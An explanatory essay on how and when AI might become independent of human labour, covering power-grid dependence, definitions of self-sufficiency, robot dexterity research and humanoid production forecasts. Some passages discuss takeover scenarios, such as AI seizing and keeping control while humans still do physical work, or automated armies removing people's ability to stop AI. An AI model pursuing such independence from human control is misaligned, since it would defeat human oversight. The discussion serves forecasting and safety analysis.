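# The order and spacing of the steps by which AI could become independent of human labour

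## What would independence from humans consist of?

Artificial intelligence depends on a physical industry, and people do most of the work in it. They mine the minerals, build and run the chip factories, operate the power plants and repair the machines. AI also depends on people not sabotaging this infrastructure, for example by cutting cables. Forecasters who study advanced AI have begun to ask in what order machines might take over the work people do in this industry, how many years would separate the first step from the last, and which job would need people longest. Their answers differ by decades, partly because they do not all define independence the same way.

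If every person vanished tonight, what would stop first, and what would machines have to do for AI to carry on?

Without human workers, electricity would stop first. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a power engineer named Una answers a newspaper column's reader by estimating how long each type of North American power plant would keep running. Coal plants need people to bulldoze fuel towards bunkers that hold between 8 hours' and a little over a day's supply, and to answer a critical alarm every one to three hours, so many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would keep their pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants might last a few days to a week, and most hydroelectric plants days or weeks. The grid would fail before its longest-lasting plants because one failure causes others. In the blackout of August 2003, more than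 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even with operators at their desks trying to prevent it. Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours.

It is only a guess, made when coal supplied about half of American electricity. On the same figures, replacing coal with gas gains the grid only a day or two. Grid operators take the point seriously. In April 2020 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, described a pandemic as a "people event", whose basic risk was the loss of the staff who operate and maintain the system. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 employees of New York's grid operator lived and slept at work that spring to keep the control room staffed.

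### Self-sufficient AI

In the January essay *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) gives the most exact account of what AI would need instead. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems together with the physical industry that supports them: the chips they run on, the factories and power plants that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain it all. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human dropped dead.

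Independence from humans would require AIs to do three things, which differ greatly in difficulty. They would have to keep running, which means doing the hour-by-hour work of control-room staff and fuel handlers. They would also have to repair and replace whatever wears out, and they would have to expand.

AI would need nearly the whole supply chain just to replace its hardware as it fails. A robot with a spanner can repair a pump, but a dead chip has to be replaced, and making a new one requires a chip factory (a "fab"), the makers of the fab's equipment, and the mines that supply high-purity quartz for silicon.

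Expansion could begin without any of that. Cotra suggests that the AIs might at first fit more copies of themselves on the same hardware by shrinking their models or making their code more efficient. Once those savings ran out, they would need more wafers, buildings and power. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for exhausted materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, all of which takes new science.

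If a fraction *d* of the machines wears out each year, and the machines can build new ones equal to a fraction *p* of the stock, the stock changes by a fraction *p* − *d* a year. It stays constant if *p* equals *d* and expands if *p* is greater. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of all chips fail each year and fabs running without people replace only half of them. The stock then shrinks by a tenth a year and halves about every seven years. Such an industry would run for a long time after people had gone, but it would not be self-sufficient.

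The standard is deliberately severe. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee are decades apart on when AI will meet it. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, is the sceptic. Both accept that weaker milestones would come earlier. These could be defined by how many people a given population of AIs needs (Cotra guesses tens of millions today), and by whether those people must be experts or could be unskilled workers who wear head cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces.

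### Four strands

It helps to split the work into four strands.

| Strand | What people do in it today | Which other strands it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Build and repair robots, carry parts to them, finish the jobs they cannot do | Fabrication for chips; energy |
| Chip fabrication | Mine the materials, build the fabs, adjust and mend the machines | Energy; robotics, once people leave |
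| Energy | Watch the controls, supply fuel, refuel reactors, mend equipment | Fabrication for control electronics; robotics, once people leave |
| Armed force | Make the weapons and serve as soldiers | All of the other three |

Much of the human work in the table is what remains after decades of automation. Lee expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that people are still needed because machines break and because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. In ordinary factories, a robot fixed to the floor does most of a job and a person brings it the box of parts. Elsewhere, the remaining tasks are spread across many locations. Someone has to climb a pole to replace a cable, or be at a mine in Chile when the equipment there fails.

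As the right-hand column shows, robots need chips and power, fabs need power and manual labour, and power plants need manual labour and electronics. On the strict test of zero people, none of the three can therefore become independent alone. A strand can come first only in the looser sense that people leave its own workplaces first. The strands also lack clear boundaries. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Aircraft need aluminium, and aluminium needs ore, machining and a great deal of electricity. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* debate, pressed Cotra on how hard it is to say where the industry that supports AI ends and the rest of the economy begins.

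Armed force belongs in the table for a different reason from robotics, fabrication and energy. In those three areas, AI depends on human labour. It also depends on people with weapons, or with access to the circuit breakers, not to attack it or cut its power. Cotra's thought experiment leaves out this second dependence because it imagines a world without people. In a world that still had people, an industry could pass her test and yet survive only as long as they let it.

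The two kinds of dependence could end in either order. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while humans still did key physical tasks for them. Mines and fabs could also be fully automated while a human army still controlled them. Industry limits the possibilities because, as Binder argues, military power rests on industrial capacity. But factories staffed by humans can make drones, so an army could be automated before industry is.

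Labour and forbearance overlap in the case of soldiers. Governments have always needed their citizens as soldiers and taxpayers, and Binder holds that this need has kept rulers answerable to them. Soldiers can refuse to fight, so automating their labour also removes one way people could decide to stop holding back.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

"Machines can do it without people" is still vague, because machines might do it badly. In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three thresholds for any sector of the economy. She defined them using *h*, the share of output the sector would lose if all the people were removed, and *m*, the share it would lose if the machines were removed instead.

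A sector reaches adequacy when *h* first drops below 100%, meaning that machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when *m* exceeds *h*, so that losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when *h* turns negative, meaning that output would rise if the people left.

Farming is Cotra's example of a sector that has not reached even adequacy. She thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and harvesters. Without people, they would fall by 100%, because no combine harvester plants, tends and reaps by itself. The two losses can add up to far more than 100% because people and machines complement each other. A sector can therefore be heavily mechanised and still produce nothing without people. The example also shows why a sector must reach adequacy before parity. As long as removing the people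 eliminates all output, removing the machines cannot reduce output by more.

Chess is at the other end. The way to win the most games per dollar is to leave humans out. A person paired with a chess program adds only expense, because they can hold a draw against another program by deferring to their own program on every move.

Each sector reaches the thresholds in a fixed order, but the sector that reaches one threshold first may not be the first to reach another. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore disagree about which sector leads if they use different thresholds. Suppose that hydroelectric dams and gas turbines, with some help from robots, could keep running without people at a tenth of today's output, while the fabs would stop completely. Energy would then have reached adequacy first. Now suppose that robots later become so good at the work inside the fabs, which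 is concentrated in a small number of buildings, that people there only get in the way, while human crews are still worth their wages on thousands of miles of remote power line. Fabrication would then have reached supremacy first.

Adequacy also has to be judged over a specified period. Una once worked at a plant whose simple gas turbines ran for three days at a time with almost no attention, apart from someone turning the output down at night and up again in the morning. Two decades ago, that plant was already close to adequate over three days, but it was far from adequate over a year because somebody had to keep gas in the pipeline.

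Self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy across the whole of AI production, with enough output to replace equipment faster than it wears out. Because the parts of AI production depend on one another, AI becomes self-sufficient only when the last indispensable part reaches adequacy. Even supremacy in chip-making would not be enough if machines could not repair the power lines. Supremacy across the whole of AI production is a much stronger condition. Cotra reasons that it would require such a range of physical and scientific skill that machines would by then beat people at any physical contest with a measurable result, including blowing things up, and that every country would already rely on a fully automated military.

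Cotra notes that switching between these definitions can easily double or triple the median estimate of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. AI might also reach adequacy without anyone knowing, because no company would hand its work over to machines as soon as they could barely do it.

### Capability and deployment

Independence could mean that AI is able to do all the work civilisation needs, or that it is already doing that work. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a test of capability alone. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, a news item on his post, an AI is general if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after people disappeared. Cotra's definition also requires AI to be doing the work already. Suppose AI could in principle run everything, but humans still built and maintained the power plants. If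 those humans suddenly died, the AIs might be short of robots with the grid already failing. They might improvise a way out, but by her definition they would not yet be self-sufficient.

Cotra deliberately includes deployment in her milestone. She expects that once AIs can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to let them, because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the capabilities arrive. She argues that the industry is less consumer-facing than heavily regulated ones and quick to adopt new technology, and that an AI company with a slow supplier could bring the work in-house. Anyone who expects a long delay disagrees with her about what will happen, and she wants the milestone to reveal such disagreements.

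There are reasons to expect a longer delay. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: better methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the slow reorganisation of work around the new tool. Lee gives a physical example, Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them six years before the debate. The company has grown a good deal since, but its robots are not everywhere, and he knows of no missing breakthrough that would explain why. He suspects the causes are reliability, repairs and thin margins.

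The evidence from office work is more ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* observed in early 2026 that models had matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Adoption may be lagging, but Epoch AI thinks the benchmark fails to capture all that the jobs involve, which would mean that models could not yet do the whole job. Starship is therefore better evidence against Cotra, though a firm delivering lunches at a small profit has much less to gain from automation than a chip-maker that cannot keep up with its orders.

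### Terms for speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run a copy for every worker replaced, not merely that one AI can perform the task. This standard falls between Buterin's and Cotra's, since it requires the capacity to run the copies but does not require anyone to have installed them. It also covers only cognitive tasks, so takeoff could be complete while people still staffed every power plant.

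An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, split the loop by what the AI improves: its own software, chip design, or chip production. An industrial explosion is a similar loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. The usual measure of its speed is doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines or an economy's output takes to double. If production doubles every year, a country two years ahead of a rival produces four times as much.

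The two explosions overlap in chip production. Davidson and colleagues describe how robots would mine and transport the materials, then build and run the fabs. Improving software requires none of this, so if the software feedback loop is strong enough on its own, AI could become far more capable on existing chips while still depending as much as before on people to keep those chips powered.

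## Would thinking be automated before physical work?

Many forecasters expect AI to automate thinking before physical work. For example, an AI could improve its own software while people still kept its chips powered. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) set out the case for this order in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note.

One argument for thinking being automated first is that AI research, the work that would speed up AI itself, is a fairly narrow set of activities done on computers, while physical industry ranges from mining to machining to repairing cables. Cognitive work also leaves more data behind. A model can use documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings to learn how office workers did a job. Physical workers leave few such records, and collecting them is expensive. Work done in software also avoids physical problems, such as parts that slip, jam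 or arrive bent.

Data on physical skill is scarce partly because people cannot put the skill into words. Roboticists use the term Moravec's paradox for the fact that chess is easier for machines than picking up a chess piece, when the opposite is true for people. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, attributes this to evolution. Our ancestors handled objects every day and rarely did calculus, so we manipulate things well without knowing how we do it. Nobody posts instructions online for how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, so a model trained on the web doesn't learn it.

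The last reason is that AI seems to be improving faster than robots. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, those rates amount to a doubling about every eight months. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double, citing Goldman Sachs figures on robot costs.

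A robot's controller is AI running on chips, so it improves at the faster rates, and only the body improves at the slower one. The difference in pace therefore implies a long delay between automating thinking and automating physical work only if robots are held back by their bodies.

### People as the hands

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers during the period when it can do the thinking but robots can't yet do the physical work. These workers would be like the unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces in the *Asterisk* debate. The AI could also use recordings of their work to reorganise whole factories, and could coordinate many people on a complicated project, changing the plan as they worked. None of this requires better robots, so it could begin as soon as the AI was good enough and workers and regulators accepted it. Office workers who could no longer earn a living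 by thinking would move into manual jobs. Even Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hopes people would refuse to live in it.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold at this stage. In the table, the low and high cases for workers and firms use the ends of the ranges that Davidson and Hadshar cite. The low case for the workforce assumes that nobody changes occupation.

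| Source of the gain | Their estimate | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three multiplied | 12, rounded to 10 | 2.7 | 14 |

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people doing the same, mostly manual, job. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best of 740, produces 1.6 times the average. A second study gives 1.9 times for such a worker. Raising everyone to that level would not quite double output, but Davidson and Hadshar round up to a doubling because AI might make people more productive than today's best workers.

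The bell curve may understate the gain. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, there is more room to improve, and differences between rich and poor countries are larger than those within one American firm. But there is a limit to what workers can learn through an earpiece. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that novice customer-support agents gained a lot from AI assistance and expert ones nothing, while experienced programmers did worse with AI on code they had written themselves. This fits the idea that AI lifts everyone towards the level of the best workers, which can happen only once. These are desk jobs, though, and physical tasks are harder to teach by explanation. Physical Intelligence likens it to telling someone how to play the violin, because the pupil still has to practise. An AI could tell a new welder which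 seam to weld next far more easily than it could teach the welder to keep a steady hand.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain from better management using the spread in productivity between firms. Moving an average firm up two standard deviations would multiply its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. They use two standard deviations rather than three because AI without advanced robots would do less to improve a firm's equipment. There is also some double counting, since good firms owe part of their productivity to good workers, whose advantage is already included in the first factor.

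The doubling of the manual workforce has the least support. Davidson and Hadshar cite no study for it, and the new workers would need equipment to work with. A second crew can run a factory that sits idle at night, but it can't get more electricity from a power plant already at full output, and chip fabs already have night shifts. Where machines limit output, extra workers would help mainly by building more machines.

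A threefold gain is therefore easier to defend than a tenfold one, at least in rich countries. With either gain, AI would need far fewer human experts but would still need people for physical work.

### Would robots follow quickly?

Binder thinks the wait for robots would be short once AI can do every remote job. Such an AI would have to control things in real time, reason about space, predict how objects move and keep learning, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require those skills. It could then use the same skills to operate machinery.

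His evidence is what people have done with crude machinery. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over fifty years, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. More recently, robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers have learned to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

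Binder's argument depends largely on AI being able to do every remote job. Those jobs include steering an underwater robot from a ship, so such an AI could, by definition, control a robot as well as a person can. An AI that did nearly all office work might still lack that skill. Physical Intelligence tested something close to this by training a standard image-and-text model on a set of household tasks, without the company's earlier training on robot data. The model completed none of the tasks. Firms might therefore automate most of their office work years before AI could do every remote job.

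Binder's examples also show only that remote work is possible, not that it is quick or cheap. He notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

### Control or bodies?

One way to test whether today's robots lack good control or good bodies is to have a skilled person steer an existing robot remotely. If the person can do a job at a reasonable speed, the body is good enough and the robot lacks only control. If the person fails too, better AI will probably not help much until someone builds a better body. The test is imperfect because operators feel little of the force on the robot's hand, whereas an AI could read all the robot's sensors directly.

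Binder says that hardware is not the bottleneck. Cotra leans the same way, because she thinks software also delayed self-driving cars more than hardware did.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and wheeled warehouse robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid robots lack the sense of touch that dexterity requires. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

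The video contains evidence for both sides. The woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, and she might have become faster with practice. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand, which most robots cannot do, and a factory that took four times as long to handle each small part would need many more workers.

Brooks also doubts that robots can learn dexterity from the data companies are collecting. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge datasets, but engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered, drawing on long experience of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and text. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch. A robot that learns from videos of hands gets no information about what the hands felt. Brooks's objection is therefore partly about how robots are controlled,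 as well as how their bodies are built.

Durability is a more basic problem. Engineers have built many robot hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

A reader of the essay described a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job, a case much like Binder's amputees. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work demands. He added that many people without arms also live well but could not do factory jobs unless someone restructured the work.

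Binder expects workplaces to be restructured. He imagines tools mounted directly on robot arms, and production processes no longer designed for workers with hands. Brooks argues against the claim that a humanoid robot can step into an existing job with nothing changed. Both could be right, in which case the automation of physical work would lag behind the automation of thinking by at least the time it takes to redesign workplaces.

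Lee shares Brooks's doubts about hands and adds the cost of repairs. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. If a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it, however good its software. He thinks durability could make up for some lack of dexterity. With plenty of cheap, reliable robots, people could do most tasks by fitting bigger knobs to machines.

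### How robots cope with the unfamiliar

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works closely with Brooks, published a list of everyday challenges called the Humanoid Olympic Games, inadvertently creating a good test of whether bodies are the problem. At the time, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He chose tasks he expected to defeat current methods, often because of the robot's hands. In IEEE Spectrum's version of the list, he calls peeling an orange "super tricky" because the fingertips must be both forceful and precise.

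By December, Physical Intelligence had robots using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. It had collected under nine hours of training data for most tasks. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson admitting he was wrong to think that spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and that handling keys needed many-fingered hands. The robots had used only cameras and pincer grippers.

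The robots' hardware did stop them twice. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, which the company expects to fix in its next version, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. But better control had overcome most of the obstacles that an expert had blamed on hardware. This is the best evidence so far for Binder and Cotra's view. However, it comes from a company testing its own robots, and a 52% success rate is far too low for a factory.

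The company also trained its robots on each task beforehand. Keeping an industry running would involve tasks that nobody had trained them for, and robots succeed less often as conditions become less familiar.

Robots cope fairly well with unfamiliar places. *π0.5* (2025), a paper on a Physical Intelligence model, reports that robots consistently succeeded at putting items in drawers, laundry in baskets and dishes in sinks in three real homes that were not in the training data. Brooks remains unimpressed by home demonstrations. He wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in mid-2026 that nobody had yet shown a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He expects dexterous hands to become generally available in 2030 at the earliest. The two accounts are compatible, since a robot may be able to clear an unfamiliar kitchen but not climb stairs.

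New objects cause more trouble. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares several models on real robots doing four tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0, succeeded about 72% of the time under standard conditions and about 58% with objects it had not seen. Another model, ACT, fell from 48% to 5%.

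A newer system, VLAct, did better. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that it succeeded 92.5% of the time on short, familiar tasks and scored 82.5% on longer jobs in unfamiliar conditions, where a comparison model scored 47.5%. The researchers gave credit for each completed step of the longer jobs, so the robot did not necessarily finish 82.5% of them. They also ran each task only ten times, and even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a robot that fails about one time in four.

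Robots do worst on new tasks. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that the robot model π0.5 scored above 80% on several tasks from its training but averaged 24% on tasks outside it. In the paper's examples, the model closed a microwave but failed to close a laptop lid. Neither task needs delicate fingers, so the difference probably lies in control. The model also scored zero on some tasks it had trained on, including fitting an object onto a square peg.

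Rivière and Denain (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of demonstrations in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI. They say the main bottleneck is that robots transfer their skills poorly to new objects, places and tasks, and they found little evidence of successful transfer outside laundry folding and tidying. But they point out that some factories and warehouses do not need such transfer, because their owners can design the surroundings around the robot. That is not possible on a construction site, which changes every day. Robots could therefore take over the work inside a factory well before they could build one.

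### Time between failures

In a factory without people, a robot must also run for a long time before it needs human help. If each action takes *t* seconds and succeeds with probability *r*, failures come *t*/(1 − *r*) seconds apart on average. A robot that picks up an item every ten seconds would fail about every three minutes at 95% reliability, about every 17 minutes at 99%, and a little less than every three hours at 99.9%.

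The best current results fall within the range of those percentages. In a one-hour uncut video, a humanoid robot made by the company Figure sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a person's speed. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that simpler machines already working in warehouses are more than 99% accurate, and possibly 99.9%.

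Figure's robot generally recovered from its mistakes without help. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves goods in and out of storage, calls a person on the rare occasions when it cannot handle an item. That is sensible in a staffed warehouse, but it would not work if no people were available.

All these figures measure how often a robot fails at its task, not how often it breaks. A one-hour run or a ten-trial test is too short to wear out a motor, so we can't use these figures to assess Lee's worry about repairs.

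The case that control is what robots lack would be stronger if success on unfamiliar tasks rose with each new AI model while the grippers stayed the same. It would also be stronger if skilled operators could steer today's robots remotely to do most of the manual work in a fab or power plant at close to normal speed. Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

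Brooks's case would be stronger if scores levelled off while the models kept improving, then jumped when someone added good touch sensors. The best evidence for Lee would be repair records showing that robots kept breaking down even after passing every test of skill. Lee says he would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids began to spread quickly, even ones with poor hands.

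## How long would it take to build enough robots?

Even if someone demonstrated a robot tomorrow that could do most manual work, factories would have to build millions of copies to make AI much less dependent on people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, so a few thousand robots would hardly reduce that dependence.

The number of robots needed depends on how fast they work. Today's robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Epoch AI, but they can work 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours over a seven-day week, or three and a half times a 40-hour job. A robot three times slower than a person would therefore do slightly more than one person's work, and one ten times slower would do about a third of it. Replacing 30 million workers, a figure chosen for illustration, would take between 26 million and 86 million robots.

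### Production so far

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months since 2022. If that pace continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

Denain and Rivière give that trend only some weight. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also wanted the robots for research or publicity, because humanoids could do little useful work. Demand for robots as workers might grow differently. However, few firms had yet invested in automated production lines or efficient supply chains, and such investment could sustain growth.

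They put more trust in the figures for four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection and security. Makers produced about 81,000 of these in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of older types was growing much more slowly. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. They also made about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, with output doubling every three and a half years.

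Humanoid production has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and projects more than 50,000 for the full year. That would be about three times the 2025 total, or a doubling about every seven months. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, which puts the latest doubling time at a little over eight months. Growth has slowed slightly, as expected with a larger base.

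Few of these robots do the work that AI depends on. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve or guide visitors in places like shops and theme parks, while factories and warehouses were still mainly experimenting. Denain and Rivière's doubts about the trend therefore still apply.

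Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For 2025, the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while CGTN (2026) reports that another firm, IDC, counted about 18,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for the world. The body didn't disclose how it counted, as 廖 (2026) points out in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. But when output doubles every eight months, a twofold error in the starting figure moves a forecast by only eight months.

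### A sudden rush of demand

A robot that could replace a worker would attract far more buyers than today's humanoids. To estimate how quickly manufacturers could respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies. The table covers the cases that don't involve drones and gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand jumped.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
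|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases closest to robotics, but leave open whether this is too high or too low for robots. The speed-up could be larger for robots because the demand for machine labour could be far larger than the demand for tanks, and manufacturers would have more money to spend on each obstacle. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products, and even synthetic rubber, the fastest case in the table, took four years to become an industry.

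Output can't rise much above its existing trend until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if cost is no constraint, though ten to twelve months is usual. Elsewhere a new plant takes two years or more, so Western firms would do better to convert car plants. Ford switched its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

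Staffing these factories looks manageable. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much floor space as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. The study assumes throughout that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers are in charge, and it mostly ignores the possibility of robots building robots.

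Parts are a tighter limit, and precision reducers are the tightest. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate the cost of a design that uses six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. Each supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids of this design a year, but only if no other customers received any.

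The next limits are only slightly higher. World output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids. Suppliers of planetary roller screws could equip 1.5 million. Cameras and batteries would not limit production.

Reducer makers could expand more easily than chip-makers. They work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres, they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily to undercut the Japanese incumbents. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand jumped. How many robots this would supply depends heavily on the design of their hands. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot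 could need three times as many reducers.

### The scenario for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario in which demand jumps at the end of 2027. They assume that by then production has reached 200,000 humanoids a year and its doubling time has lengthened to about nine months. The latest figures are consistent with this, since production ran at about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026 and would have to double roughly every ten months to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

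A nine-month doubling time multiplies robot output by 2.5 each year. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times would raise that yearly factor to between 3.5 and 5.5, and three years of such growth would take output from 200,000 to between 9 million and 34 million. Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. But makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and two years of full growth would bring output to 2.5 to 6 million.

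Their own judgement, which also accounts for reducers, is that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

The lower range is cautious, since output would reach 3.2 million a year by then if it kept doubling every nine months, even without a surge in demand. IDC (2026) forecasts far fewer, with just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, which means doubling about once a year from its own count for 2025.

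If output rose steadily over the three years to between 3 and 10 million humanoids a year, factories would have made only about 3 to 8 million by the end of 2030, well short of the 26 million or more needed to replace 30 million workers.

### A billion a year?

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave a figure a hundred times larger. He suggested in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year within five years, provided that the robots can truly substitute for people.

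Todd expects that much demand because he thinks robots will become much cheaper. A humanoid then cost about $100,000. The cost of solar power has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production, and ten doublings at that rate would bring the price of a robot down to about $10,000. If the robot worked around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. Todd expects the full cost, including repairs, electricity and computing, to eventually fall below a dollar an hour.

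He estimates how many robots could be built from the total weight of cars produced. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kilograms each they weigh 135 billion kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car plants converted to making robots produced half as much weight as before, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion.

Weight may be a poor guide to what a factory can make, because a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead. They estimate that RoboFab, a humanoid factory in the United States, could make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, after discounting its owner's target by 40%. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. At RoboFab's rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth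 of Todd's figure. But an early robot factory probably uses space inefficiently, so a mature industry could make more robots in the same area.

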